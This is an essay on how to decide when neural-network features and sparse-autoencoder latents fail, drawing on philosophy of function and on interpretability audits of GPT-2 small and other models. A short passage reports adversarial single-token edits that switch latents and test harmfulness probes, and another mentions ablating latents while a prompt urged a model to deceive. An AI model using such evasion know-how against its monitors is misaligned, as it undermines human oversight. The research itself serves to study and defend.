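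The standard objection to the historical account is that it cannot explain malfunction. Paul Sheldon Davies made this objection using the peppered moth, whose dark form spread near Manchester when soot blackened the tree trunks. Selection favoured dark wings, not wings in general. If the functional type includes only wings with the successful property, then a pale wing does not belong to it, even on a descendant of dark moths, and so cannot count as a malfunctioning dark wing. In the same way, a heart that cannot pump lacks the property that defines the functional type, so it has no function to fail at. Davies concluded that the historical account explains malfunction no better than its rivals.

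Sullivan-Bissett replies that this affects only items that were defective from the start. A heart that once pumped and then stopped had the property when it joined the type, and Davies gives no argument for excluding it afterwards. This reply doesn't help with a feature whose weights are fixed, because all its defects date from training. For congenital defects, she defines the type by ancestry together with a range of physical structures, some of which do not work. People with Holt-Oram syndrome have a mutation in the TBX5 gene and often have a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart is close enough in structure to working hearts to count as a malfunctioning heart, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue is not. A feature that handles ordinary French but misses capitals would easily count as malfunctioning too, although she admits that "close enough" is vague.

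This dispute matters less to an engineer than it seems. Millikan distinguishes items that malfunction from items that don't perform their function only because conditions differ from those in which their ancestors succeeded, and she now thinks nearly all cases are of the second kind. An engineer can record a failure in either case. But Davies's argument does show that whether a feature has a function it fails to perform depends heavily on how its type is described. If the function is to mark French, the feature has that function and sometimes fails, as when it misses French in capitals. If marking French in capitals is a separate function, the feature never had the ability and so, by his reasoning, doesn't have that function.

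### What it contributes to the network

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole system that we want to explain, regardless of the part's history. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain circulation, but to make noise if we want to explain how a doctor can diagnose a patient with a stethoscope. Most research on circuits assigns functions this way. For example, Wang and colleagues assigned GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads the role of copying names based on ablation and similar experiments on the finished model, without looking at its training.

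The activation on the menu is also correct by this standard, because it helps the model predict the next word. On the Catalan sentence, the feature makes French words more likely, as it does everywhere. This activation is an error if the capacity being explained is predicting the next word of any text, but it is neither right nor wrong if the capacity is continuing French text, since the Catalan sentence is then irrelevant. The feature's inactivity on French in capitals is an error only if the capacity includes such text, which the model does not handle well.

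Millikan objects that if a part's function is defined by what it can do now, the part can never malfunction, because anything it cannot do is not its function. Whether a behaviour counts as an error also depends on which function the part is assigned. GPT-2 small's Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the right name, which looks like an error if their role is to help name the right person, but is correct if their role is to make the model hedge, as Wang and colleagues guessed.

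A defender of causal roles can reply that a part fails when it does not make its usual contribution, but what is usual depends on the input distribution. The feature for French usually raises the scores of French words when the text is French, so by this standard it fails when it does not activate on French text in capitals. But for a customer whose French messages are all in capitals, the feature is usually inactive. So Davies is right about features at least in that neither history nor causal role determines what counts as an error until someone has decided how broadly to describe the function.

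### What the label says

If the label "text in French" is the standard, all three examples are errors. The feature should not have activated on the English menu or the Catalan sentence, and it should have activated on the capitals but didn't. This standard makes errors easy to count, but it depends on a label assigned after training. Changing the label to "French words are likely to follow" would turn the activation on the menu from an error into a success without changing the model.

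A label can still become a real requirement if someone relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of mercury in a glass tube. The mercury's height depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, so people can use the tube as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. A change in pressure causes a false reading when the tube is used as a thermometer, and a change in temperature causes one when it is used as a pressure gauge.

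The company that uses the feature for French to sort its customers' messages has given it a function in this way. For that company, an activation on an English message about coq au vin is an error, even though the same activation helps the language model. The failure is in the sorting system, and retraining the model to predict words better might well not fix it. Floridi and colleagues say that artefacts malfunction because of gaps between the function the designer intended and the purpose the user has in mind. No designer intended a function for a learned feature, so we have to compare the user's purpose with whatever training produced.

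### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to explain how a thought can be about something. According to causal theories, a brain state is about dogs because dogs cause it. A fox seen at a distance or in bad light may also cause it. We would like to say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog, but the theory equally supports saying that the state means "dog or poorly seen fox" and is correct both times. Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem.

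Suppose a unit in an image model is active on dogs and on some foxes at dusk. One analyst says that it is a dog detector that misfires on foxes. Another says that the label is wrong and that the unit correctly detects dogs and foxes at dusk. They agree about every activation, so recording more activations will not settle the matter. They disagree about whether the unit means "dog" or "dog or fox at dusk", so deciding whether it misfired or was mislabelled is the disjunction problem.

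The second analyst's method also makes error impossible, because the analyst can add anything else that activates the unit to the label. Once the label lists every input that activates the unit, the unit can't be wrong. Dewhurst's logic gate, which drifts from AND to OR, would likewise be relabeled as an OR gate that works correctly.

Measuring how much information the unit carries does not help either. Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known informational theory, used "information" in a sense that implies truth. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that misrepresentation would then be impossible if representing were just carrying information. A statistical notion of information does not explain misrepresentation on its own either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain area that responds to faces and, hypothetically, responds identically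 to electrical outlets that look like faces. The area carries reliable statistical information about "faces or face-like objects", and it misrepresents outlets only if its task is to find other people.

Dretske's solution was to appeal to learning. While a pupil is learning, a teacher makes sure that the state responds to dogs and not to foxes. Once the state has acquired the function of responding to dogs, any activation by a fox is false. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends. He also objected that a fox that activates the state after learning would have activated it during learning too, had the pupil met it then, so perhaps what the pupil learned was "dog or such a fox" all along. We can rule this out by saying that the teacher meant "dog", but then we are explaining the pupil's meanings by the teacher's, which is not the explanation philosophers wanted.

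Both objections are weaker for a neural network. Training ends when the developers freeze the weights, and an engineer can cite the people who labelled the training pictures because the engineer is not trying to explain where meaning comes from. Suppose a lower threshold makes the unit active on ten more dogs in the training set but also on two foxes, and each of these activations changes the model's answer. If every wrong answer counts equally, the lower threshold removes eight mistakes on balance, so training will tend to produce it. The activations on foxes are then a side effect of detecting more dogs. If the model's task had been to recognise any member of the dog family, those activations would have reduced the loss, and "dog or such a fox" would have been a better description. In principle, one can tell these cases apart by measuring whether the activations on foxes raised or lowered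 the loss.

This doesn't work if the training set had no foxes at dusk, because they then had no effect on the loss. It also doesn't identify which part made the mistake. The unit may have been right to respond to a doglike animal, and a later layer may have been responsible for telling foxes from dogs.

Appeals to selection also may not settle exactly what a feature is supposed to detect. Suppose rabbits evolve neurons that make them freeze when they see a dog. Freezing at anything that looks like a dog would have saved the same rabbits. Millikan and Neander answer that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not, so responding to dogs is what explains the rabbits' survival. Critics reply that, by this reasoning, the neurons should mean "predator" of a certain sort. For the image model, the choice is between "dog" and "picture that our annotators would call a dog", which differ whenever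 the annotators are wrong. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* gives this inability to assign determinate functions as the main objection to such theories.

Fodor's own solution did not rely on history. He argued that the state means "dog" because foxes activate it only because dogs do, whereas dogs would activate it even if foxes did not. One could test this in a model by editing the weights until dogs no longer activated the unit and seeing whether foxes still did. Retraining the model without dogs would not be the right test, because the dependence has to hold at a single time. But if the unit responds to pointed ears and a muzzle, an edit that stops one animal from activating it will probably stop the other. The dependence then runs both ways, and Fodor's theory does not determine what the unit means. His critics found the same problem with jadeite and nephrite, two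 minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade.

A dog feature can activate when no dog is present without being in error. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of dogs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the person has not formed a false belief. A language model's dog feature may well be active on that question too. The activation would be spurious if the feature were labeled "the text mentions a dog", but the model needs it to answer the question.

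### Three conditions for representation

Harding turned the philosophical discussion into conditions that researchers can test on a neural network. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Information is the easiest to measure. Let Z be the property and h the activations. The mutual information between them is

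I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a fifth of a company's messages are in French, so H(Z) is 0.72 bits. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and its average loss on new messages is 0.10 bits. The remaining uncertainty cannot be greater than the probe's loss, so the activations carry at least 0.62 bits of information about whether a message is in French.

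To test whether a model uses the information, researchers remove it, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and see whether the model does its task worse. This is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations. Harding suggests reducing the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, such as small linear probes. The intervention can also accidentally damage information about other properties carried by the same activations.

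Harding includes misrepresentation because people want to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. In her invented example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. For Harding, an activation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This can happen because something went wrong in the earlier layers, or because they worked as usual on a kind of input that has become more common since training. Harding notes that some theorists, including followers of Neander, usually deny that an unhelpful environment produces misrepresentation. An FMEA worksheet still needs a row for this case, with the change of inputs listed under "Cause".

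*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates the third condition as an experiment. Researchers take activations from an input that has the property and patch the relevant information into the activations for an input that lacks it. If the model then becomes predictably more likely to treat the second input as having the property, misrepresentation is possible.

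Not everyone requires that a representation be capable of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls this condition redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, and also objects to tying representation to a particular task because that makes the resulting claims less general. These choices may be reasonable for a theory of representation, but someone looking for failures needs both the possibility of error and a task.

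Even together, the three conditions do not solve the disjunction problem. The unit that is active on dogs and on foxes at dusk carries information about dogs, and later layers use that information. Patching its activation from a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat makes the model more likely to identify the picture as a dog. The unit therefore passes the tests for the property "dog", but it also passes them for "dog or fox at dusk". The researcher chooses which property to test, and the tests can rule out many bad choices, but these two properties are too similar for the tests to distinguish.

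### A network that almost implements a circuit

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example small enough to calculate by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects, say a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, are both matched or both unmatched. The correct answer is yes for two different shapes and two different faces, and no for two different shapes and two identical faces.

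One way to do this uses XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With the four objects as inputs A₁ to A₄, the circuit is

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

B₁ records whether the shapes match, B₂ whether the faces match, and C is the answer.

The neural network has four inputs x, two hidden layers h and g of four units each, and one output y. Each layer multiplies the previous one by a matrix of weights and applies ReLU. Written out unit by unit, this comes to

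h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. The paper prints the last two weights without their minus signs, but this must be a misprint, because two unmatched pairs would then give an output of 1.98, which is the wrong answer.

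For two different shapes and two identical faces, the input is x = (1, 0, 0, 0). The first matrix gives (1, −1, 0, 0), which ReLU turns into h = (1, 0, 0, 0). The second gives (1, −1, 1, 0), which ReLU turns into g = (1, 0, 1, 0). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which correctly means no. The network gets all sixteen combinations of zeros and ones right.

A network could give the right answers without working like the circuit, so Geiger and colleagues also require causal abstraction, which means that changing a part of the network has the same effect, after translation, as changing the corresponding part of the circuit. Here h₁ and h₂ correspond to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. In each pair, equal values mean that the two objects match. To test for causal abstraction, we can run the network on (1, 0, 0, 0) again, but replace h₃ and h₄ with 1 and 0, the values they would have if the faces differed.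 Then g = (0, 0, 1, 1), the weighted sum is −1.98, and ReLU makes the output 0, which means yes. Setting B₂ to 0 in the circuit also changes its answer to yes. The intervention makes h₃ and h₄ misrepresent two identical faces as different, so it also meets Harding's third condition.

Geiger and colleagues then imagine a network that only nearly implements the circuit. Two unequal inputs put it into the state it normally has for equal ones, and it gives the wrong answer. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the two inputs as being the same. Their small network can illustrate this if its inputs may take values between 0 and 1:

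| x | h | g | y | Network's answer | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0.001, 0) | (1, 0, 0.001, 0) | (0.999, 0, 1, 0.001) | 0.00801 | No | Yes |
| (0.1, 0, 0.001, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.001, 0) | (0.099, 0, 0.1, 0.001) | 0 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, neither pair matches exactly, so the answer should be yes. The output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001 = 0.00801, which counts as a no, because the network has treated 0.001 and 0 as the same.

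h₃ and h₄ represent the faces correctly, since their values, 0.001 and 0, are unequal and so mark a difference. They have these same values in the third row, where the network gives the right answer. The mistake arises later, where the network weighs one difference against the other. Baker and colleagues call this kind of error "misuse", because the information is there but the rest of the system computes the wrong result from it. Causal analysis is good at finding such errors because it can show which parts carry a variable, whether later parts use it, and at which step the network departs from the circuit.

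But there is also a description on which the network made no mistake. If a is the larger of the two differences and b the smaller, the output is

y = ReLU(a − b − 0.99(a + b)) = ReLU(0.01a − 1.99b)

This is above 0 exactly when b is less than a/199. So the network perfectly implements the rule "answer no if the smaller difference is less than 1/199 of the larger one". This rule, which corresponds to "dog or such a fox", gives the same answers as the circuit for zeros and ones.

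Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. By their own definition, a network that departs from the circuit on one input strictly implements a slightly different model. They suggest two reasons for preferring the circuit anyway. First, it may be simpler, and a general habit of ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. Second, the larger system may tend to correct the wrong answer as an error, which would make the circuit an ideal towards which the network is moving. Simplicity is a weak reason here, since the rule with 199 is short and predicts this network's outputs better. Correction is a stronger reason, because if further training on such inputs moved the network towards the circuit's answers, that would be evidence about what the training is for, although the people who choose the training data decide this.

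The causal account also assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and it doesn't settle how freely researchers may transform the network's activations before looking for the circuit in them. In an earlier experiment, Geiger and others trained a network on this task and could not match groups of its neurons to the circuit's variables until they rotated the space of activations. Most researchers allow linear changes like this one. Allowing more complicated changes makes it easier to find a match, and so easier to credit the network with representations that explain little.

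Changing what the task requires can reverse the verdicts. Suppose the inputs come from a sensor, and a difference of 0.001 is only noise that the network should ignore. The correct answer in the second and third rows of the table is then no. The network is now right in the second row and wrong in the third, the opposite of before, although its weights and activations are the same. An engineer who wants to count failures therefore has to state the required function, including how small a difference matters, before looking at the results. Otherwise, the engineer can always find a high-level model that the network implements without error.

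## When a feature fires on the wrong input, has it failed?

A spurious activation in a neural network occurs when a feature or latent is active but the condition it is supposed to mark is absent. It is the counterpart of a valve's spurious trip. To count spurious activations, a tester first has to specify that condition, because the activations alone do not determine it (the disjunction problem). The tester also has to choose the minimum activation strength that counts.

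### Precision and the threshold

Let τ be the level above which a latent counts as active. Its precision is the share of its activations that are correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

An input on which the latent is above τ is a true positive if the condition is present and a false positive if it is absent. TP and FP are the numbers of each. At a precision of 0.8, one in five of these inputs is a false positive.

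Suppose a latent is meant to mark passages about cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that computers use to encrypt messages. In this invented example, a tester runs it on 1,000 passages, 100 of which are about such keys.

| Threshold τ | Active, about cryptographic keys | Active, about something else | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 190 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |

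The latent is the same in all three rows. A higher threshold removes spurious activations but discards correct ones too. Precision also depends on the mix of passages, and would fall if fewer of them were about cryptography.

Researchers choose different thresholds. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) counts any activation above zero. It uses artificial activations built from 16,384 features the researchers made themselves, so they know exactly when each feature is present. Even so, no type of SAE they tried was perfect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts an activation as a false positive only if it exceeds half the latent's maximum on the text it is supposed to mark. If that maximum were 30 in the invented example, τ would be 15 and none of the 190 spurious activations would count. For a company that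 uses the latent as an alarm, the sensible threshold is the level at which the alarm sounds. The model's later layers may have no such threshold, because a weakly active feature can have a weak effect.

### The latent for cryptographic keys

The audit that put GPT-2 small's accuracy at 79.7% looked for latents that are more active when the model fails. It used 300 indirect object identification prompts, like the one about Mary and John, and a public SAE with 24,576 latents for the residual stream at layer 8. It averaged each latent's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt, then compared the 61 failures with the 239 successes using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. A d of 0.8 is large by convention.

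After correction for multiple comparisons, 146 latents differed significantly between failures and successes. Latent 17,491 had the largest d, 2.93. Its activation averaged 10.3 on failures and 0.18 on successes. On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, language models had labelled it as marking references to cryptographic keys, and one of these labels had a quality score of 96 out of 100.

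In each prompt, someone gives another person one of eight objects, one of which is "the keys". None of the prompts is about cryptography.

| Object in the prompt | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| The other seven objects | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

The latent is active on the prompts with keys and almost nowhere else. If its function is to mark cryptographic keys, every activation in this sample is spurious and its precision is 0, but its precision is close to 1 if its function is to mark the word "keys". As an alarm for model failures, it has a precision of about 42/45, or 0.93.

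### Three controls

The audit tested whether the word "keys" causes the failures by triggering the model's representation of cryptography, which would then interfere with the choice of name. It ablated the latent by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts. If the latent caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level of the other prompts, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, from three right answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change.

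For the second control, the audit trained classifiers to predict from the activations whether the model would fail. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random failure a higher score than a random success (guessing scores 0.5). A classifier using only latent 17,491 scored 0.839, one using the top hundred latents scored 0.927, and one using the 768 raw activations, without any SAE, scored 0.929. The SAE therefore labels the signal but does not make failure easier to predict. These results have little bearing on what causes the failures.

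The third control repeated the audit with prompts generated from five random seeds, including the original one. Prompts with keys failed between 75% and 93% of the time in every run, but latent 17,491 came first only in the original. This change in ranking is not very damaging, because the top three latents in the original run had d values of 2.93, 2.90 and 2.89. A few different prompts could easily reorder them, and every latent that came first in another run had been in the original top five. Most of the 146 significant latents probably respond to the same prompts, since only five remained significant when the audit left out the prompts with keys. But that comparison included only 19 failures, so it would also have missed weaker effects.

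### Correlates and causes

A latent can be active on most failures without causing any of them if something else causes both the activation and the failures. Here the word "keys" could activate the latent and separately lead the model to the wrong answer. The latent would then predict failure very well, but removing it would not prevent the failures.

The separate route may be the model's tendency to continue "The keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house". The audit took the model's single most likely continuation as its answer, so a model that puts "the" first fails even if it gives Mary a higher score than John. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the right name scored higher than the wrong one. This explanation is a guess, but comparing the two names' scores on the 45 prompts would test it. If it is right, the circuit for choosing names may be working normally on many of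 these "failures".

The ablation can also miss a real but modest effect, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found such effects in the same model on the same task, after training an SAE and selecting latents that were much more active for one name than for the others. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, in the direction its selectivity predicted, but the average difference before ablation was 3.73. With fifteen ablated at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts. The more selective of these latents tended to have less causal effect (a correlation of −0.56), so picking the most selective latent is a poor way to find a cause.

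The result of an ablation can also depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines latents that each respond to one token, in six language models and three families of SAE. Ablating such a latent lowers that token's score, but for some tokens the latent is necessary in one family and redundant in another. The failed repair in GPT-2 small is therefore evidence against this latent being the sole cause at layer 8. The cause could still be spread over several latents or located in an earlier layer, as the audit acknowledges.

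Even a latent that influences the answer may not be what makes it wrong. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment on 800 true-or-false statements in which sixteen latents were ablated while a prompt encouraged the model to deceive. Ablation changed the model's answer from "true" to "false" on 86 statements and from "false" to "true" on only 4, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the latents had pushed the model towards saying "false", whether or not that was correct.

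*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes of error on a larger scale, in two newer models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Latents predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of about 0.72. Many of them, like the latent for keys, mostly tracked something incidental, such as the wording of the prompt or the letter of the correct option. The researchers discarded the worst of these and intervened on 55 of the remaining latents by zeroing them, setting them to their average, or strengthening them. When they intervened within the text of the question or the options, they corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen latents. The difference is real, but in 41,280 such interventions they turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones.

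Before calling a latent a cause of failure, we would want to see that suppressing it corrects wrong answers more often than it spoils right ones. We would also want to test the reverse by adding latent 17,491 in GPT-2 small to prompts about the other seven objects. If the model then began to fail on those prompts, the latent's direction would be sufficient to cause failure, even though removing it does not restore the right answer.

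### A confused model, a mixed latent or a narrow label

Whether or not the latent causes any failures, its activation on ordinary keys needs an explanation, and there are three.

GPT-2 small itself may process house keys partly as if they were cryptographic keys, since it is a weak model and a short sentence gives it little context.

Alternatively, the model may keep the senses apart while the SAE merges them into one latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows one way this can happen in a toy model with 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE allowed 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With only 5 allowed, it mixed features that tend to occur together, and this affected every latent. An SAE with too few active latents could well blend a feature for the word "keys" with one for encryption, since technical text often contains both.

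The latent may instead correctly mark the word "key" in any sense, under a label that is too narrow. Evidence for this comes from the tokens that latent 17,491 promotes most strongly, which include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". These look much more like the second halves of "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding" than the cryptography terms the audit takes them to be. The language models that wrote the labels may have received mostly passages about encryption.

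To separate the three, a researcher could collect sentences that use "keys" in each sense, check that the latent is active on both, and train two classifiers to distinguish the senses, one using the raw activations at layer 8 and the other using all the SAE's latents together.

| Raw activations separate the senses | Latents separate the senses | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model confuses them | Change the model |
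| Yes | No | The SAE has merged them | Retrain the SAE |
| Yes | Yes | The label is too narrow | Rewrite the label |

In the last row, other latents represent the word's sense, so no information is lost if this one marks only the word. A positive result for the raw activations would need a follow-up, because they may contain information that the model doesn't use. The researcher could swap the part of the activation that distinguishes the senses and see whether the topic of the model's continuation changes from doors to encryption.

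*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test on GPT-2 small, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. The test checks whether the same latent is the most active on the shared word in both sentences. A false positive here is a pair with different meanings but the same top latent. SAEs distinguished different meanings more often from about layer 6 onwards, which makes it somewhat less likely that the model still confuses the senses of "keys" at layer 8. The measure is imperfect, because the most active latent may not be about the word's meaning, and an SAE that activates at random would score very well at telling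 meanings apart. Still, this result and the promoted tokens together make the narrow label the most likely to be right.

If a company used latent 17,491 to flag messages about cryptography, each alarm on a message about house keys would be a systematic failure of the flagging system, whichever of these explanations is correct. The explanation determines what an engineer would enter under "Cause", and therefore the repair. In GPT-2 small itself, a spurious activation of this latent has not been shown to affect the answer, so the engineer would have nothing to enter under "System effect".

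### Spurious activation in other models

Single words can also trigger latents with labels for something more complex, such as reasoning. Ma and colleagues studied latents that other researchers would take to mark reasoning, in several models including Gemma 3 12B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. In each setting, they picked the hundred latents whose activation differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They then took web text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each latent. Depending on the model, layer and data, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, including small effects and using the best of several ways of inserting the words. Counting only large effects, the range in the main experiments is 23% to 66%.

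They offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that reasoning text produces the activation

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread over many other directions. Let the SAE have one latent for each direction, all at right angles. The loss is then lowest when each latent equals the activation along its direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or is zero if the activation is smaller than that. Take a cue of strength 1 and a remainder of the same overall strength spread over 100 directions, so that each gets about 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the latent for the cue keeps a value of 0.8. Most of the others fall below 0.2 and become zero, and on average only about 1% of the remainder's squared strength survives. The SAE keeps the word and loses nearly all of the reasoning,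 even though its directions are perfect.

Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what activated each of 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted words, and then write counterexamples. It found text that activated the latents but contained no reasoning, often because of openings like "Let's break down", and paraphrased reasoning that did not activate them. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is strict, because a deliberate search can find counterexamples even for a latent that is rarely wrong on ordinary text. It also applies only to single latents, and the models may represent reasoning across many of them.

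An adversary can also search for such inputs. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for single-token changes that would switch a chosen latent on or off in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and succeeded with over 60% of the latents they selected. But replacing a word with a synonym never switched a selected latent on or off, although it did change which latents were most active overall.

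Li and colleagues also trained probes on the models' own activations to detect the general character of a text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the changes, the probes missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. The researchers conclude that the attacks mostly affect the SAE and leave the model's representation largely intact. That is convincing for broad properties like harmfulness. But the attacked latents often mark narrower properties, and the model's own features for those may have changed too.

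## When a feature stays silent on an input it should catch, has it failed?

A missing activation occurs when a feature or latent is inactive even though the condition it is supposed to mark is present. If a company uses the latent as an alarm, a missing activation is like a shutdown valve that stays open during a fire, and is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. It is also harder to notice, because researchers mostly learn what a latent does by reading the passages that activate it most, which don't include the ones it missed.

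### Recall and sensitivity

Recall is the share of inputs with the condition on which the latent is active:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

FN is the number of false negatives, inputs on which the condition is present but the latent doesn't exceed its threshold. The invented latent for cryptographic keys exceeded its three thresholds on 95, 80 and 40 of the 100 relevant passages, so its recall fell from 0.95 to 0.80 to 0.40 as its precision rose. Researchers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The latent's F1 scores are 0.49, 0.80 and 0.57, so the middle threshold is the best compromise if both kinds of error matter equally.

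Calculating recall requires a list of the inputs that have the condition, and for most latents nobody has one. Researchers can instead measure sensitivity, the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to those that already activate it. In medical statistics, "sensitivity" means recall, but here it is measured against the latent's own examples. A latent labeled "harmful requests" that responds only to requests about explosives could have perfect sensitivity, although its recall for harmful requests would be very low.

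*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) classes a latent that goes silent when it should be active as a failure mode of the SAE. The usual overall scores can hide this failure. The paper points out that an SAE can have a reconstruction score of 0.99 while 5% of its latents behave wrongly, as long as the others compensate.

### The sparsity penalty

The simplest cause of silence is the sparsity penalty, which moves every latent towards zero, as in the calculation for reasoning text. To see why, take a single direction of length 1, and suppose that the model's activation has strength a along it. One latent, with a value z that cannot be negative, has to reconstruct this. Writing the constant in the penalty as 2λ avoids a fraction later, and the loss is then

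(z − a)² + 2λz

Its derivative is 2(z − a) + 2λ, which is zero at z = a − λ. If a is less than λ, this value is negative and the ReLU rules it out. The loss then only rises as z increases from zero, so zero is the best value. Both cases together give

z = max(0, a − λ)

The latent is silent whenever the strength is below λ, and it reads λ too low everywhere else. With λ = 1, the error is small for strong activations and total for weak ones:

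| Strength in the model, a | Value of the latent, z | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% |

This underestimation is called shrinkage. The forum post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* notes that statisticians know the same effect from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. It also reports that in the first five layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model with six layers, the SAEs' reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original activations.

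Shrinkage can be partly repaired. The post describes training the decoder further, with an adjustable scale for each latent and no sparsity penalty. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's copy damages the model's predictions, and this training removed about a quarter of that damage. Because the encoder stayed fixed, the repair could strengthen a weak latent but could not activate a silent one. Under the simple derivation, shrinkage should not depend on how often a property occurs, yet the latents that were active more often needed more scaling up. The penalty on a single direction is therefore not the whole explanation.

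In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) instead changed the SAE's design so that it selects which directions to use separately from estimating how strong each one is. This addresses readings that are too weak, but any SAE with few active latents must still leave out some weak signals.

The model itself still has the property in this case, because its later layers read the original activation, where the property has a strength of 0.8 regardless of the SAE's output. Silence below λ can also be correct, because a weak reading may be interference from other features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of their artificial features more variable, the F1 score of every type of SAE they tested fell, which they attribute to weak activations becoming hard to tell from interference.

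### Feature absorption

A latent can also be silent on a property that is strongly present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) was the first paper to describe how this happens when one property implies another. Its main example is the word "short", which always starts with S.

Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On other words starting with S, the activation is u, and on "short" it is u + v. An SAE with two latents can represent both kinds of word exactly in two ways:

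| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | u and v | u and (u + v)/√2 |
| Values on another word with S | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sum of values on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Dividing by √2 keeps the merged direction at length 1. Without a fixed length, training could avoid the penalty by making all the values small and all the directions long. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is 2 for the separate latents and 1.41 for the merged one. The merged latent still has the lower loss after allowing for shrinkage. With λ = 0.1, the lowest total loss on "short" is 0.38 with separate latents and 0.27 with the merged one.

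The general latent now has to be silent on "short", or the reconstruction would contain u twice. In training, its encoder can learn to subtract the evidence for that word by computing ReLU((u − v) · x), which gives 1 on other words with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

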